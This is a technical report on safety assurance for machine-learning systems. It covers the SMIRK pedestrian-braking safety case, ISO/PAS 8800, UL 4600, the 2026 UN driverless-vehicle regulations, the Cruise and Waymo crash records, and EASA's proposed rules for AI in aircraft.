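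SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Violating either half of this requirement is hazardous. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to correct it.

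Borg and colleagues kept the operating domain small so that they could finish the argument. The domain covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. It excludes people sitting or lying on the road.

At the second stage they turned the main requirement into six numerical ones:

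- The detector must be right in at least 93% of images when the pedestrian is within 80 metres.
- It may miss at most 7% within 50 metres.
- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It must place the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
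- It must process at least ten images a second.

The 80-metre distance fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. The detector is also required to work for people of any size, appearance or upright pose.

### Requirements for data

At the third stage the team wrote 20 requirements for the images, which must be relevant to the operating domain, cover it completely, be balanced and have accurate labels. A table links these to the safety requirements. For example, the box that marks a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit, because the detector can't learn to locate people to within 50 centimetres if the boxes are drawn loosely. This labelling rule is therefore part of the safety case, and someone has to show that the data meet it.

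All the images come from the simulator, which had eight suitable human figures. The team ran 616 scenarios with each, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance, and 100 more with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to provoke ghost braking. They kept the figures for training and testing apart:

| Data set | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
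| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This prevents the network from passing the tests by memorizing a figure, but it also undermines the claim that the data are balanced. The team found that the shares of men, women and children in the complete data set were similar to those among people killed in Swedish accidents. However, the training data included only two men, one woman and no children.

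At the learning stage, the team trained the detector, a small version of the widely used YOLOv5 network. It gives each detection a confidence score, and SMIRK accepts detections that score above 0.448. The team chose this threshold to produce one false detection per 1,000 images on part of the development data. On the internal test images, the rate was 4.2 per 1,000, mostly because the detector mistook cones for people.

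### A check for unfamiliar images

The second network is meant to catch such mistakes by detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on the development images, it should rebuild similar images well and others badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

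The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It could recognize nightfall or heavy fog, but not a cone, which changed too little of a picture that was mostly road and field. So they gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to a fixed shape. They also switched it off for objects closer than ten metres, where it was unreliable, and decided that an object rejected once would stay rejected.

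### Verification and deployment

At the fifth stage, engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 verification images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
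| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector exceeds the limit on false detections without the check, but SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid with the check in place. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones to count as correct detections. Braking for them would have been right.

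However, SMIRK fails the written requirement in the last row, which allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences. The result was 2.3%, but Borg and colleagues compare it with a limit of 3% and count it as a pass.

At the deployment stage, the researchers tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, and in one of these SMIRK hardly slowed the car before the impact. It did not brake for any of the objects.

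### One branch of the argument

AMLAS arranges the claims and evidence in a safety case as a tree. The branch for verification reads as follows in SMIRK:

- Claim: the model meets its safety requirements.
  - Claim: the verification was independent of the development. Evidence: a log recording that engineers from the company Infotiv led the verification, while another company, Semcon, led the development with support from the research institute RISE.
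  - Strategy: test the model instead of trying to prove its behaviour mathematically. Justification: methods of proof are less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5.
    - Claim: the model meets the requirements on the verification images.
      - Claim: the test results show this. Evidence: the results in the table above.
      - Claim: the images are sufficient to test what the requirements intend. Evidence: the verification log.
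      - Claim: the test platform represents the one on which the model will operate. Evidence: the verification log.

The tree makes it easy to see which claim an objection applies to. The discrepancy between 1% and 3% counts against the claim about test results. Companies' fear of liability makes the claim of independence harder to check. Borg and colleagues report that industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply responsibility, so the team largely removed the record of who contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens its work.

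### The construction worker

Because an average can hide poor performance on one group, the team reported results separately for men, women, children, runners, walkers and people partly outside the picture. They treated children as the most difficult group, and showed that SMIRK missed children within 50 metres in only 0.81% of images.

In the published counts, most of the extra misses caused by the check involve someone else, the construction worker, who is the only man among the verification figures. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and adding the check raised that to 2,600. He accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the 2,762 extra misses, all of which happened within 50 metres. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is 3.2%.

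The autoencoder was trained on people in casual and office clothes, so it probably flagged his work clothes as unfamiliar. A check meant to reject unfamiliar objects can therefore also reject people who look different from those in the training data. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that puts a vehicle into a safe state when its AI fails without warning, and argues that the monitor could serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. SMIRK has no state that is safe against both of its hazards. When it rejects an image, it leaves the braking to the driver, which is the right response if the object is a cone but puts a worker in danger.

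In SMIRK's favour, it braked for the worker in all four of his simulated encounters and in four repeats with slightly altered conditions. But a system that failed in 9% of such encounters would still pass all eight 47% of the time. Above 45 km/h, the car is still more than 50 metres away four seconds before a collision, and the check caused no extra misses at that distance. The danger is greater at lower speeds, or when somebody steps out close to the car.

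### Where the limits came from

The team took the 93% figure from a worked example in AMLAS and adapted most of the other limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They took the four-second rule from an earlier detection system and checked it against braking distances. They justify the 93% by empirical validation, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. This validation shows that SMIRK can reach the figure, but not that reaching it makes a system safe enough. To show that, someone would have to start from a tolerable collision rate and work out how many misses it permits, given how often people step into the road and how often the driver brakes in time.

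The autoencoder's threshold is also open to question. The team set it to reject about as many images as there were cylinders in the validation data. The threshold therefore depends on how many cylinders they chose to include, a number unrelated to how often a real car meets an unfamiliar object or person.

### A simulator as evidence

The claim that the test platform represents the operating platform is true almost by definition, because SMIRK operates only in the simulator. Its developers say that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They also acknowledge that hardly anything in the scenes varies except the clouds, and that nothing appears beside the road unless they put it there. The network has therefore never had to distinguish a person from a dog or a road sign. All human figures have the same radar signature, and all objects share another.

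Borg and colleagues reply that the requirements would carry over to a real car, while the work on data and deployment would change most. They add that developers increasingly combine simulated and real images, and that half the project's money came from industry, which suggests that companies found it relevant. These are good reasons to reuse the method, but they do not show that the measured miss rates would hold on a real road. The team recommend comparing simulations with physical tests, and some of them had found in earlier work that two simulators could give considerably different results for very similar scenarios.

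Tests on real photographs suggest that the difference could be large. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the average miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight methods, including newer detectors, and found that overall accuracy masked differences by pose and by how much of the person was hidden. SMIRK's only test with partly hidden pedestrians used figures cut off by the edge of the picture, and SMIRK with the check missed 22% of them. Its operating domain excludes people half hidden by a parked van.

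### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024) gives guidance on safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for cases where the AI is not good enough. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI that doesn't perceive the vehicle's surroundings, such as AI used in an engine controller to improve performance.

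ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and a life cycle for data sets. The life cycle begins with an analysis of how faults in the data could cause harm, followed by requirements, design, verification and maintenance. After release, developers collect data from vehicles on the road, re-evaluate the safety argument periodically, and approve the model again if they retrain it. Redoing the argument by hand each time would be laborious, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds few tools that automate AMLAS tasks such as managing evidence and generating the safety case.

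ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore gives principles for an argument that each project must construct. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes somebody has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which nobody has done for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. A team following ISO/PAS 8800 could therefore take its 93% figure from an example, as the SMIRK team did.

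Published applications so far cover parts of the process. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge. This is a simple test case because it involves no complex sensors, and the developers need only ISO 26262 for the conventional parts and ISO/PAS 8800 for the learned one. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) works through one driving feature and lists the sources from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements, including shortcomings that developers discover during operation. If a system like SMIRK missed construction workers on real roads, its developers should write a new requirement to cover them.

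*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) follows a requirement for 10,000 labelled images. Reviewers check that the requirement is unambiguous, that it serves a safety requirement, and that the number is large enough for the operating domain. Whether 10,000 is enough depends on how many groups the developer wants to make claims about. If the images are independent and the detector misses no pedestrians, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.03%. If the images are divided equally among 50 combinations of clothing, pose and lighting, each combination has only 200, and the developer can claim only a miss rate below 1.5% for each. The study suggests filling gaps in the test data with generated scenes, but developers would then have to show that these resemble real road scenes, as they would for SMIRK.

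Researchers have also extended the methods to other kinds of AI. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers safety case templates for models that turn images and language into driving actions. These models may not have a separate pedestrian detector whose misses testers could count.

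In February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which was at an early stage in October, is due to become a full international standard. The same ISO working group has also been preparing two technical reports since June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. One report will contain worked applications, and the other will cover how to measure the safety of AI in vehicles.

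## Driverless vehicles: UL 4600 and the 2026 United Nations regulation

When SMIRK wrongly rejected an image of the construction worker, the driver could still brake. A driverless car has no such backup, so its developer must show that the whole vehicle is safe on a clear country road, at night, in roadworks and after a crash. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system (ADS). UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for ADS. Neither the standard nor the regulations rely on a fixed pass-or-fail test.

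### Miles without a death

A brake regulation can require a car to stop from 100 km/h within a set distance, because a car that does so on the test track will also do so on a similar road. Driving as a whole has no representative test. If regulators publish their scenarios, developers can tune the software to them. Even if regulators keep the scenarios secret, they can test only a tiny share of what a car will meet in traffic. The next software update may also change how the car responds.

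Another approach is to let the car drive and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how long that would take. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The failure-free trial formula used earlier for the robot's stop function gives the distance a car must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

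*n* ≈ ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the trial. Like the robot's detector, a car with half the permitted failure rate would still probably fail. Passing would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. If a car really is 20% better, its developer would need about 11 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about five centuries.

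Commercial fleets can now cover such distances. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. But a regulator needs to know whether the cars are safe before they carry passengers, and strictly speaking, the mileage count restarts whenever the developer changes the software. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so developers can gather evidence about injury rates much sooner.

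### Prompts instead of pass marks

UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the first draft. The standard requires a safety case for the complete vehicle and everything its safety depends on, including maintenance, software updates, data connections and the people who assist it remotely. An argument like SMIRK's would be one part of that safety case.

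UL 4600 gives the developer long lists of prompts, which are topics for the safety case to address, along with examples of good practice and common mistakes. Some prompts are mandatory, but a developer can set others aside if it gives a reason. A prompt about road users, for instance, might lead a team to check how the car responds to someone in a wheelchair or a person directing traffic by hand. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests.

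The prompts help engineers who would otherwise forget a hazard, but they do little to stop a company from answering them badly. UL 4600 therefore also requires an independent assessor to check whether the argument is complete and supported by the evidence. The assessor may work for the same company if the company can show that the assessor is independent enough. This makes assessment easier to arrange, but it means conformity to UL 4600 does not prove that anyone outside the company has seen the evidence.

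Some claims in a safety case will turn out to be false once the cars are on the road. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to revise the argument or fix the car.

Suppose a developer claims that its cars pass within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 30 km/h no more than once in 10,000 hours of driving. A fleet that drives 20,000 hours a week should then record at most two such events a week on average. If the claim is true, the chance of recording nine or more in a given week is at most about one in 4,000. A developer that records nine therefore has strong evidence that part of its safety case is wrong, even though nobody has been hurt. A count of crashes would have shown the problem much later.

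### What the United Nations rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members come from all over the world. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after release, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page in a database of vehicle regulations. Testing supplies much of the evidence for the safety case.

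A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for assigning responsibility for safety, finding and controlling risks, supervising suppliers and learning from incidents. These procedures must cover the ADS from development until the last car using it is taken out of service, and auditors examine them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objected that the draft did not specify how often audits must take place or what qualifications auditors need. It also argued that good procedures do not guarantee any minimum level of safety, and that proof of safety should come from the safety case.

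In the safety case, the manufacturer describes the operating domain, including the roads, speeds, weather, lighting and other traffic, and argues from evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk there. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an American law firm's account of the draft, describes this argument as central to the rules. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case. UL 4600 specifies whether the reviewer may be an employee, but the Alliance points out that the draft does not.

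The evidence must combine results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible, and authorities may run their own tests to confirm the results. Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these tests could take place inside the operating domain, at its boundary or outside it. A car that meets sudden fog must respond sensibly even if its maker never claimed that it could drive in fog. The carmakers consider the rules on simulation too detailed, since they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. But a regulator has reason to ask about simulation, since the whole safety case for SMIRK rested on one simulator.

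After release, manufacturers must monitor the cars, notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, and report periodically on wider trends. Each vehicle carries a recorder for data relevant to safety. The Alliance warned that the draft's injury threshold, which depends on medical attention, could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wanted any American version to require more data, including the miles driven with the ADS engaged, which are needed to judge whether a given number of crashes is high or low.

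The first version leaves some topics for later, and the drafting group's list of these includes remote assistance, in which a person in a control centre sends advice to a car when its software cannot select an action. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework, not a final validation of the technology.

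### Unreasonable risk

The rules set no numerical limit on risk. The draft requires an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and to be free from unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral values. This definition is close to Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk and is just as hard to measure.

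A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, with allowance for national differences, and no method would count as better than another. One method is to model the driver. For example, a model driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 50 km/h in about 28 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead and the ADS hits them, it fails, because the model driver would have stopped in time. If the pedestrian steps out at 20 metres, the ADS passes because the model driver would have hit them too, even though a faster system might have avoided the collision.

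Another method compares the vehicle's crash rate with that of a group of real drivers. It can give a different result, because a car may pass every braking scenario and still crash too often by driving into situations that a careful driver would have avoided. Manufacturers may choose their method, so two companies with similar cars could present safety cases that are hard to compare.

The carmakers' Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about much else, but both told the US government that the careful driver is not yet a measurable standard. The Alliance proposed relying on "unreasonable risk" alone for the time being. This would suit American law, which already uses the term to define vehicle safety, but Consumer Reports observes that US regulators mostly decide what is unreasonable in cases about defects. Those cases arise once the cars are on the road, so an American authority that wanted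 to approve a driverless car beforehand would have few precedents to follow.

One clause seems stricter than any comparison with human drivers, since it forbids the ADS's driving behaviour from causing a collision. The Alliance called this unachievable, because sensors can become obscured and other road users are unpredictable. SAE, the engineering society, proposed interpreting the clause in the guidance as requiring the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision the ADS helped to cause during its road tests, and to show before approval what it had done about it. SAE also proposed that a fault found after release should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one. That would bring the rules back to the engineering definition of risk, but they would still not set a limit on it.

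Assessing risk also requires deciding who counts as being at risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The experts noted that the draft already requires cars to deal with animal behaviour, wondered whether insects would count, and postponed the question.

### Two treaties and two kinds of obligation

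WP.29 adopted the same requirements twice, under two treaties with different members. The votes in the table come from The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote on 24 June 2026 | Unanimous; more than half of the 62 parties took part | 13 countries in favour |
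| Main car markets | EU, Japan, United Kingdom | United States, Canada and China, as well as the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| Who checks the safety case | An approval authority, before sale | Whoever national law appoints |
| Approval valid in other countries | Yes, where they apply the regulation | No |
| Legal effect | Expected at the end of January 2027 | Established on 24 June 2026, but binds manufacturers only through national law |

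UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote. Countries can add their own conditions. In Britain, a company will still need authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation*.

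Countries that voted for the Global Technical Regulation have made a weaker commitment. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, states that each is expected to start its national procedure for adopting some or all of the text, and to notify WP.29 in writing if it can't. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721, appeared on 30 July and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) had reported that the national rules would be more detailed than the global ones.

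Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards have to be objective. According to the Alliance, NHTSA also has no legal power to approve a safety case before sale. The Alliance adds that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft expects. If that is right, European authorities will have the power to refuse a weak safety case but may not always recognize one. Consumer Reports fears that in the United States, without an independent assessment, the safety case could become paperwork that only its author has judged.

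### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

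Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent reported that the software had detected a collision but mistaken it for an impact on the side of the car, and its programmed response to that kind of crash was to move out of traffic. The woman's legs were visible to one of the cameras, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. The careful-driver standard is vague, but the car clearly fell short of it in this case.

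The draft UN regulation requires a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance objected that this seems to assume an agent will be nearby immediately, whereas emergency response times vary widely across the United States. The objection has some force on a fast road at night, but there is no good reason for a car to move when it cannot detect whether someone is underneath it.

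Road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. In its recall notice for 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance is between 5% and 39%. An engineer would have been more likely to find the fault by asking what the car should do after hitting an unidentified object than by running the fleet for another few million miles.

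The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told the authorities. The day after the crash, staff showed officials a video of it in several meetings. Many employees already knew about the dragging, but they did not mention it and relied on the video to show it. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive.

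California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that had left out the dragging. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

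The United States already required crash reports at the time, so a new duty to report would not have been enough. The UN rules add a data recorder and an audit of how the company handles incidents. Both would make it harder for a company to leave out a fact like the dragging, if the authority reads the data itself rather than waiting for the company to explain them.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's record is much better, and it is large enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published this comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to the end of January 2025. The crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires, and the mileage comes from Waymo. The team compared these with crashes of human-driven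 cars on the same types of road in the same areas, and adjusted the figures for injuries never reported to the police.

| Outcome | Crashes compared | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | Between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | Between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Suspected serious injury or death | All types | 85% | 39% to 99% |

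Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less frequent. The team divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse, although the rarer types contain too few crashes to tell whether Waymo was better or worse. The interval for serious injuries is also wide because there were few such crashes.

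Insurance claims give a similar result. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have made. Claims do not depend on whether somebody called the police, which helps with one weakness of the crash comparison.

Waymo's employees took part in both studies, so an independent one would be useful. But the crash reports are public, and errors in the mileage would have to be enormous to explain the difference. The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. The studies' comparison group includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas the UN rules set the standard at a competent and careful driver. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average, a fleet with 80% fewer than average, roughly Waymo's overall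 figure, would still have 60% fewer than careful drivers. Careful drivers would have to be at least five times as safe as the average to match or beat the fleet.

The comparison can establish very little about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, ordinary driving would lead to 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate is below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human average. The study also covers city streets but not freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public in November 2025. Speeds are higher on freeways, and a mistake is more likely to be fatal.

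In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to the idea that a car is safe enough once it crashes less than people do. They note that comparable drivers are hard to find, and warn that total risk could fall while the risk to some people rises. Waymo's figures show that pedestrians and cyclists were both safer, which partly answers the second objection. The figures do not show whether children or wheelchair users were safer, because the crash types do not count them separately.

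A good average safety record can also hide a specific, recurring danger. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. By December 2025, the Austin school district had counted about 20 times when Waymo cars had driven past such a bus, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall. Nobody had been hurt, so the injury statistics did not include these events. In a safety case with a performance indicator for school buses, the first few events would have been enough to refute the claim that the cars stop for those buses.

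## Machine learning in aircraft: the EASA proposal and ED-324

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's software before the aircraft carries passengers, and for critical functions they expect the manufacturer to account for every line of code. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists tasks for which the industry is considering AI, including spotting other aircraft in camera images, helping pilots land and detecting wildlife on runways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first rules for such systems in November 2025. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing ED-324, a technical standard that manufacturers hope to use to comply with those rules.

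### How authorities approve conventional software

The two main standards are ARP4754, which covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C, which covers software. Under ARP4754, engineers assess what would happen if each function failed, and the worst effect determines that function's development assurance level, from A to E. DO-178C then sets the objectives that the software team must meet at that level.

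| Level | Worst effect of failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every statement and decision, and the effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as death or serious injury of a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every statement and decision |
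| C | Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No requirement |

These probabilities apply to large aeroplanes. As under IEC 61508, a team that meets the objectives for its level does not have to calculate a failure rate for the software itself.

Suppose a system has to warn the pilots when a fuel tank falls below 200 kilograms. The team breaks this requirement into smaller ones, such as how often to read the sensor and what to do with an implausible reading. At levels A to C, they must trace all the code to these detailed requirements and test it against them. A reviewer can also work back from the code to the requirements. If some code serves no requirement, the team has to remove or justify it, because it might do something that nobody wanted.

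In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer find that a trained network breaks this chain for the same reasons it does not fit IEC 61508. Nobody can trace its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to requirements, and a single test can meet the coverage targets in the last column.

Using a network in an aircraft adds a problem after training, because engineers train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one on board. If the conversion rounds the weights, for example, the network in the aircraft differs slightly from the one they tested.

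### Levels of authority

EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, adapts the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. It classifies AI by how much authority it has in relation to the people who use it. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide to the proposal from a drone-rules website, gives examples for the four sublevels that it covers:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
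|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information that people have | Enhanced weather radar |
| 1B | Supports their decisions | Suggesting a route |
| 2A | Takes directed decisions automatically, under supervision | Adjusting the autopilot |
| 2B | Collaborates with people, under supervision | Managing several air traffic control tasks |

Level 3, in which AI may act with little or no human intervention at the time, is outside the proposal.

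Even a level 1 system, which only gives advice, could kill everyone on board if it gave bad advice about an approaching aircraft. The proposal therefore also requires a risk assessment, which sets an assurance level. According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn in service. A manufacturer can still update a model, but has to train it offline and put the new version through a controlled change process.

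The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority. Level 2 gives AI some authority, under supervision. The conflict may not be urgent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told the same publication that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 systems before 2035.

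### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement for the broken chain is learning assurance, which means planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must perform as required, including on inputs that it did not see in training. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the model, which makes a W. Its main steps are:

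1. Derive requirements for the learned component from those of the aircraft system, and define its operating domain.
2. Collect and label data that represent that domain, and keep the training, validation and test sets separate.
3. Choose the type of model and the training method, then train the model and record how each version came about.
4. Verify the trained model on independent data, including its response to small changes in the input.
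5. Convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. Verify the converted model again, as part of the complete system.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives little guidance on the first step, in particular on how to derive the network's operating domain from assumptions about the whole system. Mistakes in this step affect all the later ones, because the domain determines which data count as representative.

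For the fourth step, EASA wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than in its tests. A simple limit, which holds with 95% confidence for *n* independent test images, is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

If a network gets 1% of 100,000 images wrong, its true error rate is below about 1.4%. But this rate is an average over the operating domain. If fog makes up 1% of the domain, the network could fail every time there is fog and still get the same result.

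EASA therefore also asks for evidence that the operating domain has no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each. As with the robot's test scenes, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With ten intervals per variable, five variables give 100,000 cells and twenty give 10²⁰. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so developers have to describe its domain by a few properties of the scene, such as distance and visibility, and may leave out an important one.

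### People and the remaining risk

Some weaknesses will remain after these steps, so EASA adds requirements for the people and equipment around the model. Users need explanations that help them judge the model's output in the time they have. A pilot who sees only "descend to 9,000 metres" cannot tell whether the system has taken a storm into account. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. Developers also have to provide workable alerts, training and a way to override the AI.

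If developers cannot explain a model's internal logic well enough, EASA expects further measures to reduce the risk, such as a conventional monitor that can reject the model's output. Recorded data help operators notice when performance declines and help investigators after an accident.

### The second proposal

The first proposal is a general framework, which EASA still has to connect to the rules that manufacturers, airlines and air traffic services already follow. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's outline of the task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to ground handling.

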